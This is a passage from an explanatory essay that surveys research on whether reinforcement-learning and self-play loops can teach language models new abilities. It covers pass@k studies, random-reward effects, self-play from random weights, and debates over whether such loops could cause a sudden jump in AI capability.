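| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model does far better on a single attempt. With eight or more attempts, the base model solves more problems because it still occasionally solves the hard ones. A 2% solve rate is also easy to lose in training. If the model makes eight attempts at such a problem, all eight fail 85% of the time. The problem then contributes nothing to training, while updates from easier problems keep changing how the model answers everything.

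Yue's team also compared which problems each model solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed, and missed four that the base model had solved. The base model also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the team checked this on only two problems.

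A model with 1,024 attempts will hit some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, where lucky guesses are a bigger worry, the counts were five of six and four of six. Passing a full set of program tests by luck is close to impossible, and the curves crossed on programming problems too.

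If they are right, the base model limits what this kind of training can do, but the limit is high. In the run above, the base model could solve 69% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each, while the model trained for 450 steps solved 28% in one attempt. The gap between these two scores was more than 40 points for all six training algorithms the team compared. A loop could therefore improve a model a great deal in practice without teaching it anything new.

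AlphaGo Zero's network started from random weights, so no pretrained model limited what it could find. Yue and colleagues think a language model's pretraining both makes further learning possible and limits it, because the space of possible text is so large that an answer far from what the model already writes is almost always nonsense and earns no reward.

### Longer training

One reply was that the trained models in this comparison had trained too briefly or on the wrong tasks. The ProRL project trained a small model for much longer and reported progress on puzzles that the base model did badly on. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) then checked ProRL's models question by question, with up to 8,192 attempts on mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles.

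The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Both models solved another 2,388. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%. The trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on three other kinds of puzzle, so ProRL did extend what the model could solve on some kinds of puzzle.

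Some of the 48 and some of the 175 are due to luck. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average has more than a one-in-three chance of never solving it in a given set of 8,192 attempts. But luck alone should produce similar numbers of gains and losses, and every model that Wu and colleagues examined lost more than it gained.

They also point out that "cannot solve" has no exact meaning for a language model, because the model gives every possible answer some probability, however small. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, this only shows, with 95% confidence, that its solve rate is below about 1.2%. It is more useful to ask whether training can make a model often produce an answer that it almost never produced before.

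*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) contains a counterexample to the pattern of base models catching up with their trained versions when both get more attempts. Mistral-Small-24B eventually scored higher with one attempt than its base model had with eight. The paper also reports a lead of 13 to 30 points over the base model that lasted up to 128 attempts. Some other base models needed more attempts than that to catch up, but a gap that wide at 128 doesn't look about to close.

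### Starting from practically never

The best evidence that training can add ability comes from tasks that the base model never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, based their tasks on Manufactoria, an old browser game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a new programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen a solution in pretraining.

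A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none, which puts its average solve rate below about one in 4,000. Training with a pass-or-fail reward failed because, with a solve rate of effectively $p = 0$, the model had no successes to learn from. It was then trained with partial credit for each test that a program passed. This alone soon stopped helping and produced almost no complete solutions, but it improved the model enough for training to continue with the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps the model still solved under 1% of the puzzles, then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

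It's hard to describe this as drawing out something the model already did. Still, people helped a lot by designing a family of 742 similar training puzzles with graded tests. In another set of tasks, which simulated bouncing balls, the trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of skills they had practised, but they mostly failed when a problem needed a different idea.

More computation doesn't seem to help a model learn a task it never solves, unless it has something easier to learn from first. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four methods on a path-finding task that the base model never solved. None of them worked, even though two ran for about five times as long as the others. All four succeeded on a version that the base model already solved about 20% of the time.

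Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the most convincing way to reconcile these results. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The pretraining problems took two to ten operations. Further training on problems in that range improved single attempts but did not change pass@128, which is Yue's result. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could only just solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on harder problems. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations did not help because they were too hard for the model.

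They then varied how much of the pretraining data used a second kind of story. Reinforcement learning could carry the skill over to those stories, even for the longest problems, when they made up 1% of the data, but not when they made up 0.1% or none. These models are tiny and the tasks are artificial, but the pattern fits the larger experiments. Pretraining seems to need to supply a small amount of the right material, and training on problems at the right difficulty can then build quite a lot on it. Proposers aim for that same difficulty, so self-set tasks need not be limited to sharpening skills the model already has.

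### What the 2026 studies found

Later work has mostly explained the crossing rather than overturned it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the fact that training and testing count different things. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and its solve rate really is 1/8, then its pass@256 is

$$1-\left(\tfrac78\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 1.4\times10^{-15}$$

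That can't be improved, but the problem keeps producing updates, and each one makes the model's answers more alike. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, the model's pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, so stopping early would have kept most of the benefit.

Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more went from solved to unsolved, so the average hid the gains. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their rule penalises wrong answers even if all eight are wrong, whereas DeepSeek's would have provided no training signal. Their final method matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four benchmarks, but three of the differences were under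 half a point, and the fourth, a ten-point gain on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems out of 30.

Other studies disagree about how general the damage is. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces it to problems that the base model solves only with repeated sampling. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) attributes it to fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same questions, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to discover. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the base model would eventually overtake the trained one.

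*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain, which came with help from a teacher model. Its method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. In each of three rounds, the teacher supplied written reasoning for 20 problems at or beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve. Yue's team had similarly found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. Sixty problems' worth of reasoning is very little data, but a closed loop has no teacher to supply it, unless search or an easier version of the task can take the teacher's place.

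Two papers examined what training changes in a model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that training mostly reordered tokens to which the base model already assigned high probability, and rarely promoted an unlikely one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

Both results favour Yue's side, but reordering likely tokens can improve a model more than that description suggests. Suppose a solution depends on 20 choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 20% of the time. It will write the whole solution about once in 100 trillion attempts. If training made the model usually choose correctly at each step, a practically impossible problem would become easy, even though no unlikely token had been made more likely. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on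 how the term is defined.

### Random rewards and the trouble with Qwen

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse when their rewards were also unrelated to correctness.

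Random rewards can't tell a model which answers are right, so the improvement has to come from somewhere else. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping.** The training rule limits how far one update can change a probability. Shao's group think this limit favours habits the model already has, and Qwen has a useful habit of reasoning in something like code.
- **Contamination.** When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them exactly. Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. The model may simply have been recalling answers, and on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, the gains largely disappeared.
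- **Strength.** A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's output is, much like methods that train a model to be more confident without rewarding correctness.

Contamination alone can't explain why random rewards sometimes improve a model. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems to study versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions barely improved under any reward, while later ones improved when the rewards were correct. Once pretraining had moved to a final, more carefully selected mixture of data, random rewards sometimes produced large gains too.

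In one test, two versions of the model trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The version from the end of ordinary pretraining never got above 9.5%. The other had seen only 5 billion more tokens, from the selected mixture, and the best of its 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80%. The average gain was only 4.5 points, so random rewards are unreliable. Another test replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and one run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. With the instruction removed as well, scores did not improve. The model apparently had the ability after pretraining and needed only a rough signal to bring it out.

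This matters because many self-play experiments use Qwen models. If a random reward can produce almost three-quarters of the gain from a correct one, a higher MATH-500 score is weak evidence that a model's self-written tasks taught it any mathematics. The same effect may help explain how R-Zero's 4B model could still improve in a round when fewer than half of its labels were correct. It also fits the Absolute Zero results, in which Llama gained much less than the Qwen models.

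The 21-point effect was measured on Qwen2.5-Math, though, and most self-play papers used other models in the family, so subtracting it from every result would be wrong. Comparisons between two methods on the same starting model are more reliable, since both methods benefit from whatever the model had already learned. Results on benchmarks newer than the model are also more reliable. Chen and colleagues found that marking can inflate gains too. When they accepted a correct answer in any box in the output, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark, so part of the usual improvement is learning where to put the answer.

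### Starting with no text at all

Removing the pretrained model is the cleanest way to find out what a loop can create. Minimo did this in a small area of mathematics, starting from axioms. In September 2026, Cowsik and colleagues ran a far broader test of whether two networks with random weights could make up data for each other that would help them predict real text, images and sound.

One network, the generator, writes short computer programs. A simulated machine runs each program and records the bytes it outputs. A second network, the learner, trains to predict each byte from the ones before it, as a language model learns to predict text. The simulated machine is a universal Turing machine, which means it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. There is therefore a program for every pattern a computer could generate.

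The programming language is based on Brainfuck, which has eight instructions for moving along a tape of numbers, changing them, looping, reading and printing. In the program `+[.++]`, the first symbol sets a cell to 1, and the loop then prints the cell and adds 2, so the output is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. No program can crash, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and the two ends of the tape are joined. Random programs therefore always produce something to learn from, so the training loop can start without pretraining.

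#### Why difficulty is not enough

The team first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. But the machine also supplies random bytes for programs to read, and if a program copies them to its output, the learner can predict that output no better than chance and learns nothing from training on it. In earlier systems, a solve rate between 0 and 1 at least ruled out tasks of this kind, but predicting bytes has no equivalent of a solved task.

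The reward they chose measures whether a program's output would push the learner in the direction it has already been moving. Let $\theta_e$ be the learner's weights in round $e$, and $\theta_{e/2}$ its weights halfway back to the start. For a program with output $y$, the reward is

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_e),\; P \odot (\theta_{e/2}-\theta_e)\right\rangle\right|$$

$L$ is the learner's prediction error on $y$, and its gradient $\nabla L$ shows how each weight affects that error. $P$ rescales each weight by the step size the training algorithm currently uses for it. The angle brackets multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results.

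As an example that leaves out $P$, suppose a learner's two weights have recently moved by (3, 0). A program whose gradient is (−0.5, 0.1) earns 1.5, because learning from it would continue the same movement. A burst of random bytes might have a much larger gradient, say (0.05, 2), but it earns only 0.15 because that gradient lies mostly along the other weight. A program the learner has mastered has a gradient near zero and earns nothing. The idea is that real structure keeps pushing the weights the same way, while the effects of noise cancel out over many rounds.

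This is close to the ideal that Zhao and colleagues described for Absolute Zero, which was to reward a task for the improvement it brings. Cowsik's team also tried a more literal version, rewarding programs for the actual fall in the learner's error after one update, but the results were much poorer, perhaps because a single update is a very noisy measure.

#### What the learner could predict

The learner then predicted real data without any further training. The table gives the 1-million-parameter model's error in bits per byte. Lower is better, and giving all 256 possible byte values equal probability scores 8. In the second column, random programs replace the generator. In the third, the generator trains as usual, except that the team shuffles the rewards among its programs.

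| Data | Random programs | Shuffled rewards | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| Source code in C | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Formal proofs | 7.39 | 4.39 | 3.38 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

These gains are real, and the networks achieved them without training on any text or images. But at this size, the learner still predicts text worse than a table of English character frequencies, which gives an error of roughly 4.5 bits. Large language models trained on web text get to about 1 bit or less.

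The third column raises a problem for the theory behind the reward. Shuffling the rewards breaks the link between each program and its reward, yet about three-quarters of the improvement on text remains. The generator still replays, varies and retrains on its earlier programs, and that alone may steer it towards regular output. The proper reward improves results on every dataset in the table, most of all on photographs, but it accounts for less of the progress than the headline suggests.

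#### The power law

The team then trained models of several sizes, all under 25 million parameters, and averaged the predictions of several models together. On each kind of data, the best error for a given amount of computation $C$ followed

$$L(C) = E + AC^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is a floor that more computation never gets below. For web text $\alpha$ was 0.123, so halving the distance to the floor takes about 280 times as much computation. Published exponents for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which would mean about 1,100 times at best. Self-play also had the higher exponent on images, audio and DNA, and the lower one on formal proofs and C code.

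A higher exponent doesn't mean that self-play will overtake ordinary training. The exponent describes how fast the error approaches the floor, and the self-play floor is higher. Cowsik and colleagues explain this by splitting what a model learns from data into two amounts. Call them $F$, for particular facts about the world, and $U$, for patterns that turn up everywhere, such as copying, counting and nesting. In their account, the error is a sum of four parts:

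$$L = L_{\min} + a\,N^{-\delta} + b\,F^{-\beta} + c\,U^{-\gamma}$$

Here $N$ is the model's size, $L_{\min}$ is the error that no model could avoid, and the other letters on the right are constants. Self-play increases $U$ but leaves $F$ alone, so the term with $F$ stays the same and adds to the lowest error that self-play can reach. The formula is only a rough illustration, since taken literally that term is infinite when $F$ is zero. The team assumed this form because it fits the curves, and has not tested it separately.

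Comparisons with two other sources of artificial data help show what the generator contributes. Models trained on random programs from the same language improved much more slowly than the self-play models as computation increased. The team found no Fibonacci sequence in 164 million random programs, whereas the generator had produced one by round 512. Models trained on text from random grammars, which are small sets of rules for building nested sequences, did better than the self-play models on text and code but considerably worse on images, music and speech, which suggests that someone who knows what kind of data is coming can still design a better source for it by hand.

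Self-play also gave the learner some ability to pick up a task from examples. With enough examples, it could reverse a string, look up items in a list and follow a stack of stored values almost perfectly. It made progress on adding two numbers and on finding the largest or smallest of several. Neither of the other kinds of artificial data taught all six skills.

#### Facts, languages and the choice of settings

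No amount of this training will teach the learner that Paris is the capital of France, or what any French word means. Nothing in the loop would favour a program that prints a French dictionary over one that prints an equally regular dictionary of a language nobody speaks. Such facts have to come from contact with the world. The learner can pick up some of them from a document as it reads, but only within its limit of 4,096 bytes.

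Cowsik and colleagues also used natural data to decide what kind of artificial data would work. They chose the learning rates, the batch size and the penalty on the generator by checking the learner's error on web text and DNA, and they picked the reward after trying several at small scale. They acknowledge that the settings leak a little information. The language also has ten shortcuts based on patterns that are common in human-written programs, although the random-program baseline had them too. A handful of settings can't hold much information about English, so this doesn't undermine the result.

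Self-play looks more useful as a first stage of training for anyone who has real data. The team trained a self-play model with 24.4 million parameters on natural data in the ordinary way. It needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish learning, compared with 496 million when starting from random weights, and 421 million tokens of images compared with 588 million. The reduction was less marked for text. Most of the difference in error had disappeared by the end of training. The figures also exclude the computation used for self-play, which the team argues a developer would run once and reuse.

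## Whether such loops could produce a sudden jump in capability

AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge within days. If a language model could improve as quickly at everything people use language models for, governments and companies would have little time to react. A jump here means a gain in weeks or months that would have taken years on the earlier trend in capability.

Anyone who expects self-training to cause a jump has to believe four things:

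1. The loop keeps improving the model without new human data.
2. Each round is quick.
3. The gains spread to tasks that no program can check.
4. The gains come on top of the current trend. If AI companies already train their models this way, the trend already includes the benefit.

With only the first two, the loop would produce an excellent theorem prover, but progress in the rest of AI would continue at its usual pace.

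### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson began arguing in 2008 about "foom", their word for a single AI system quickly outgrowing the rest of the world. Hanson thought ability came mostly from accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, which no single project could build quickly. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter more than either.

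In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view that AI capability could rise very quickly, or "foom". The program had become stronger after DeepMind discarded human knowledge of Go, and its design was simpler, with one network instead of two. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself. Most of Yudkowsky's case for foom had been about AI that improves itself, so he took this as a sign that very fast gains might not require self-improvement. He hadn't predicted AlphaGo, and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

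Yudkowsky expected the reply that Go is a closed system. Hanson's side could still say that the real world contains vital facts that an AI can only learn slowly, however fast it thinks. Yudkowsky called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if it is false.

In reply, Hanson agreed that an economy run on AI could grow faster than today's, but he compared AlphaGo Zero to sorting algorithms and linear regression, simple, general tools that do certain jobs better than any person. Computer science has produced many such tools, and most useful software is still a complicated combination of them. He therefore saw AlphaGo Zero as little evidence that the last tool needed for human-level AI was near. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, averaged over all fields.

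Later developments have counted against that estimate. A reader who found Hanson more convincing than Yudkowsky suggested a good test at the time, which was whether AI systems would keep gaining ability over the years without getting more complex. The results so far favor Yudkowsky, since one general kind of network now writes code, proves theorems and holds conversations. But these networks learned from trillions of words of human writing, which is the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson had stressed and that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

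Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, questioned how sudden the progress in Go had been. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, he put the earlier rate of improvement at about 200 Elo points a year. By DeepMind's ratings, its best program in 2017 was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so Go had seen 16 years' worth of progress in five. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the extra computing power the program used while playing, and noted that ratings from self-play exaggerate the gaps between strong programs. He first said DeepMind was about five years ahead of schedule, but settled on about ten after working through the numbers.

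Even by Christiano's figures, Go programs made a sudden jump in ability, but he argued that this happened in a field where hardly anyone had invested. In his view, new technologies make big leaps while they are small and don't matter much. Once an industry spends billions on one, many teams look for each improvement, and progress gets steadier. He agreed that AI's ability to improve AI would develop extremely fast if it developed the way AlphaZero did.

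Yudkowsky distrusted the measures used to show that progress is smooth, arguing that with hindsight someone can usually find a measure on which it looks smooth. He also doubted that smooth progress in a technology means smooth effects, since having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism may give less than 10% of the impact.

Language models fit Christiano's picture of a heavily funded industry much better than computer Go did, so one laboratory is less likely to get ten years ahead with a new training method. It could still happen, because an industry can spend heavily on one approach and neglect another.

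### Whether the loop can keep going

In 2023, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the industry had neglected an important ability, which he called "autonomous learning". A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, he wrote, will come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero could do something similar, but the language models of the time could not. Byrnes proposed that fast takeoff might begin when somebody got autonomous learning to work stably in a language model. AlphaZero was one of the first systems of its type to work at all, and it was superhuman within days.

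Another participant in the same discussion accepted that an AI that learned as efficiently as people do, with a far larger memory and longer life, would improve explosively, but saw no reason to expect autonomous learning to arrive suddenly. That would require human data to run short, researchers to fail for years to find a substitute, and then someone to find one that worked very well before anyone had found one that worked passably. Only then would a company suddenly get the equivalent of, say, 100 times as much computation. The same scenario would apply to any large improvement in algorithms.

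Research published since then fits the reply better. STaR already worked passably in 2022. ReST-EM, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Absolute Zero each added something, but no single step looked like a hundredfold gain. Still, none of these loops learns the way Byrnes's mathematicians do, so the development he had in mind may not have happened yet.

The writer Gwern Branwen asked where the improvement in any such scheme comes from. In Go, more computation amounts to more data, but a language model that trains on its own text gains no new information about the world. It only gets faster at reaching answers it could already have reached by thinking longer. In his experience, this kind of training stopped working after two or three rounds, though he treated theorem proving as a special case. Another participant pointed out that even if the gains are limited, they could still be large.

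R-Zero later behaved much as Gwern described, but the loops with an outside checker kept going for far longer. (Chen and Li's proof that a loop can keep multiplying its theorems also assumes a reliable checker, and it says nothing about depth.)

In early 2025, Gwern wrote that every problem one of OpenAI's reasoning models solves can become training data for the next model. He guessed that people at OpenAI might feel they had "broken out" and passed a critical threshold. Another reader illustrated this idea with curves from a 2021 study by Andy Jones, which show how self-play improves with computation.

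Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On every board size, the program at first plays no better than chance, then improves steadily and levels off at perfect play. Each extra row and column multiplies the computation needed to start improving by about 4 and the computation needed for perfect play by about 7. Over the six steps from the smallest board to the largest, the first requirement grows about 4,000-fold and the second almost 120,000-fold.

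The reader who brought up the curves compared small Hex boards to mathematics and code, and large ones to writing fiction. If the analogy holds, self-training might do nothing in some fields today only because nobody has spent enough computation on them. But Hex has a perfect verifier for boards of every size, whereas in fiction more computation would only train the model further to satisfy a flawed judge.

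On the rising part of the curve relating playing strength to computation, ten times as much computation adds about 500 Elo points. On a fixed set of chips, a program that reached a certain strength after one day would gain the next 500 points by day 10 and another 500 by day 100. Progress from self-play therefore looks very fast at first and then slows down. Go had a jump because programs passed human level while they were still improving quickly over days and weeks. Nobody knows where human level falls on the curve for most other work.

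### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Among checkable tasks, AI has gone furthest in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in a piece of the same title, agents running an internal model found the proof about 88 hours after launch. Putting it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

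In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than all the Lean people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

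These results support the case for a jump in one respect. Lean can verify a 17-million-line proof that nobody has read from start to finish, so it can still check a model's proofs when they are beyond human ability, just as the rules of Go still determine the winner when the players are better than any human. A loop that relies on human judges can't reliably reward work that the judges don't understand.

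They are much weaker evidence about self-set tasks, because a proof shows what a trained model can do, not how it learned to do it. OpenAI said it began the work partly because of a "step change in performance of our internal model". The cause could have been self-training, a larger model or better data. Some of the public argument about the training is instead about whether OpenAI used people's sessions with its tools. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, putting their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and, as Willison quotes him, did not get an answer.

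People also contributed a good deal to the Riemann proof. Alpöge says he started the search in an easier setting, then moved it to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Humans posed both problems. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, which otherwise argues for very fast progress, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a fair reply about the usefulness of AI, but for self-training, Ord's point concerns the proposer, which Go never needed, and the proofs are mostly evidence about the solver.

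Progress in mathematics has still been very fast. In Patel's summary, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely manage any high-school competition problems in 2024, and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. If progress were this fast in every field, it could fairly be called a jump. Mathematics probably moved so fast partly because it has the best verifier of any subject, but it also had a great deal of human material to learn from and plenty of investment.

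### How long forty rounds take

A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts needs, on average, a million attempts to collect 1,000 successes. At the solve rate of 0.26 that Absolute Zero's reward favours, it would need about 3,800. If each attempt were a software repair at the maximum length Meta allowed, the million attempts would use 131 billion tokens, more than 50 times as many as one of Meta's entire training runs.

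The number of rollouts needed per success drops quickly once training takes hold. If every round doubles the solve rate, a success takes 1,000 rollouts in the first round, 500 in the second and 250 in the third, and after nine doublings the model solves the task about half the time. The first two rounds account for three-quarters of the total rollouts. A loop can therefore look stuck for a long time and then improve abruptly, much as the model of Sun and colleagues did on its factory puzzles. But this jump is limited to one family of tasks. If the loop moves on to new tasks that the model solves only 1 time in 1,000, it again needs 1,000 rollouts for a success. A good proposer avoids most of those rollouts by supplying easier steps in between.

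A company with enough chips can run the model's attempts in parallel and finish a large amount of computation quickly. AlphaZero's four hours of chess training would have taken more than two years on a single chip. The rounds of training still have to run in sequence, because each one starts from the model that the last one produced.

| Time per round | 40 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.7 days |
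| 1 day | 40 days |
| 1 week | 40 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 2.3 years |

A round lasts at least as long as the slowest attempt the loop waits for. In the longest theorem-proving runs, Lean timed out on a proof after 200 seconds. A software agent may need hours, and an AI research experiment often requires training a model, which can take weeks. Rounds of an hour are realistic for mathematics and short programs, the tasks on which loops already work best.

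A participant in the discussion of Byrnes's scenario used an example to show how the time experiments take limits an AI that does research. A human takes a week to design an experiment that has a 50% chance of success, while an AI takes an hour to design one that has a 75% chance. Each experiment then runs for three weeks. The human gets a success every 56 days on average and the AI every 28, so the AI is only twice as productive even though it designs experiments dozens of times faster and succeeds more often. It could do better by running many experiments in parallel, if it had enough chips and if later experiments didn't depend on the results of earlier ones.

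### From checkable tasks to everything else

In the experiments in earlier sections, training on one kind of task mainly improved performance on similar tasks. The main exception was Absolute Zero, in which training on programming puzzles made Qwen better at mathematics, probably in part because of what the model had learned beforehand.

Large commercial models are uneven in ability too. Patel (2026) writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He adds that it does practically everything better than GPT-3 did, and explains that methods carry over to other fields even where skills don't. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also works for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and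 simple code, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

This is true of methods in general, but less clearly of self-training loops. To use one in a new field, developers also need a way to check answers there, which a better training algorithm doesn't provide.

The reader who used the Hex curves argued that an AI that was superhuman only at mathematics, code and robotics could build more computing power and use it to master persuasion, politics and poetry, even if its original skills didn't transfer to them directly. This is plausible, but it depends on factories, power plants and real customers, which are slow in the way described in the table above.

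Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating. A model that sets its own tasks can draw only on the approximate picture it already has.

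The self-play experiment of Cowsik and colleagues supports the objection for facts, but the objection is much weaker in mathematics and seems too sweeping for ordinary pretraining. Patel describes a study he commissioned that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the progress than network designs did, and the main improvements in the data were better filtering and better synthetic text. Christiano goes further, arguing in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it.

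David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Three of its later hires worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II. Investors evidently trust Silver's record, but that record is in games, so the funding is little evidence of whether the method will work where there is no score.

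### Is the gain already in the trend?

DeepSeek published its R1 models in January 2025, and OpenAI had released reasoning models before that, so the progress of 2025 and 2026 already includes the gains from training models on answers that a verifier accepts. To cause a jump above that trend, self-training would have to add something new, most obviously tasks that the models set themselves, on a far larger scale than anyone has published.

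The published comparisons don't suggest that self-set tasks would add much progress. Starting from the same model, Absolute Zero did about as well as systems trained on human-made problems, Explorer-Zero did worse, and Self-Guided Self-Play only slightly raised the limit on how many of its theorems the model could prove. However, these experiments were small, and human-made tasks were still available. Self-set tasks should matter more to a developer who has used up the human-made ones, but even then their first effect might be to sustain a trend that would otherwise have flattened. Such a trend can continue for years without a visible jump.

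Outsiders may also see a jump that didn't happen, because a year of steady progress can look like a single leap when a company reveals a model it had kept internal. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could have followed the month-by-month improvement of the internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If a real leap did happen inside a company, outsiders wouldn't know until the company disclosed it.

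### Forecasts that rest on automated research

Many forecasters expect a jump soon, but usually because they think AI will automate AI research. The AI Futures Project published one such forecast in November 2026. The group's largest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

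Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now all expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will reach the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

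Patel changed his mind in the same month and for similar reasons. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, and he now expects it by 2030. He cites METR's work and Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. He also treats mathematics as a preview of what AI could do to AI research. He argues that persistent trial and error would be worth even more to AI companies than it has been in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, while the companies mostly want to know whether a new training recipe works.

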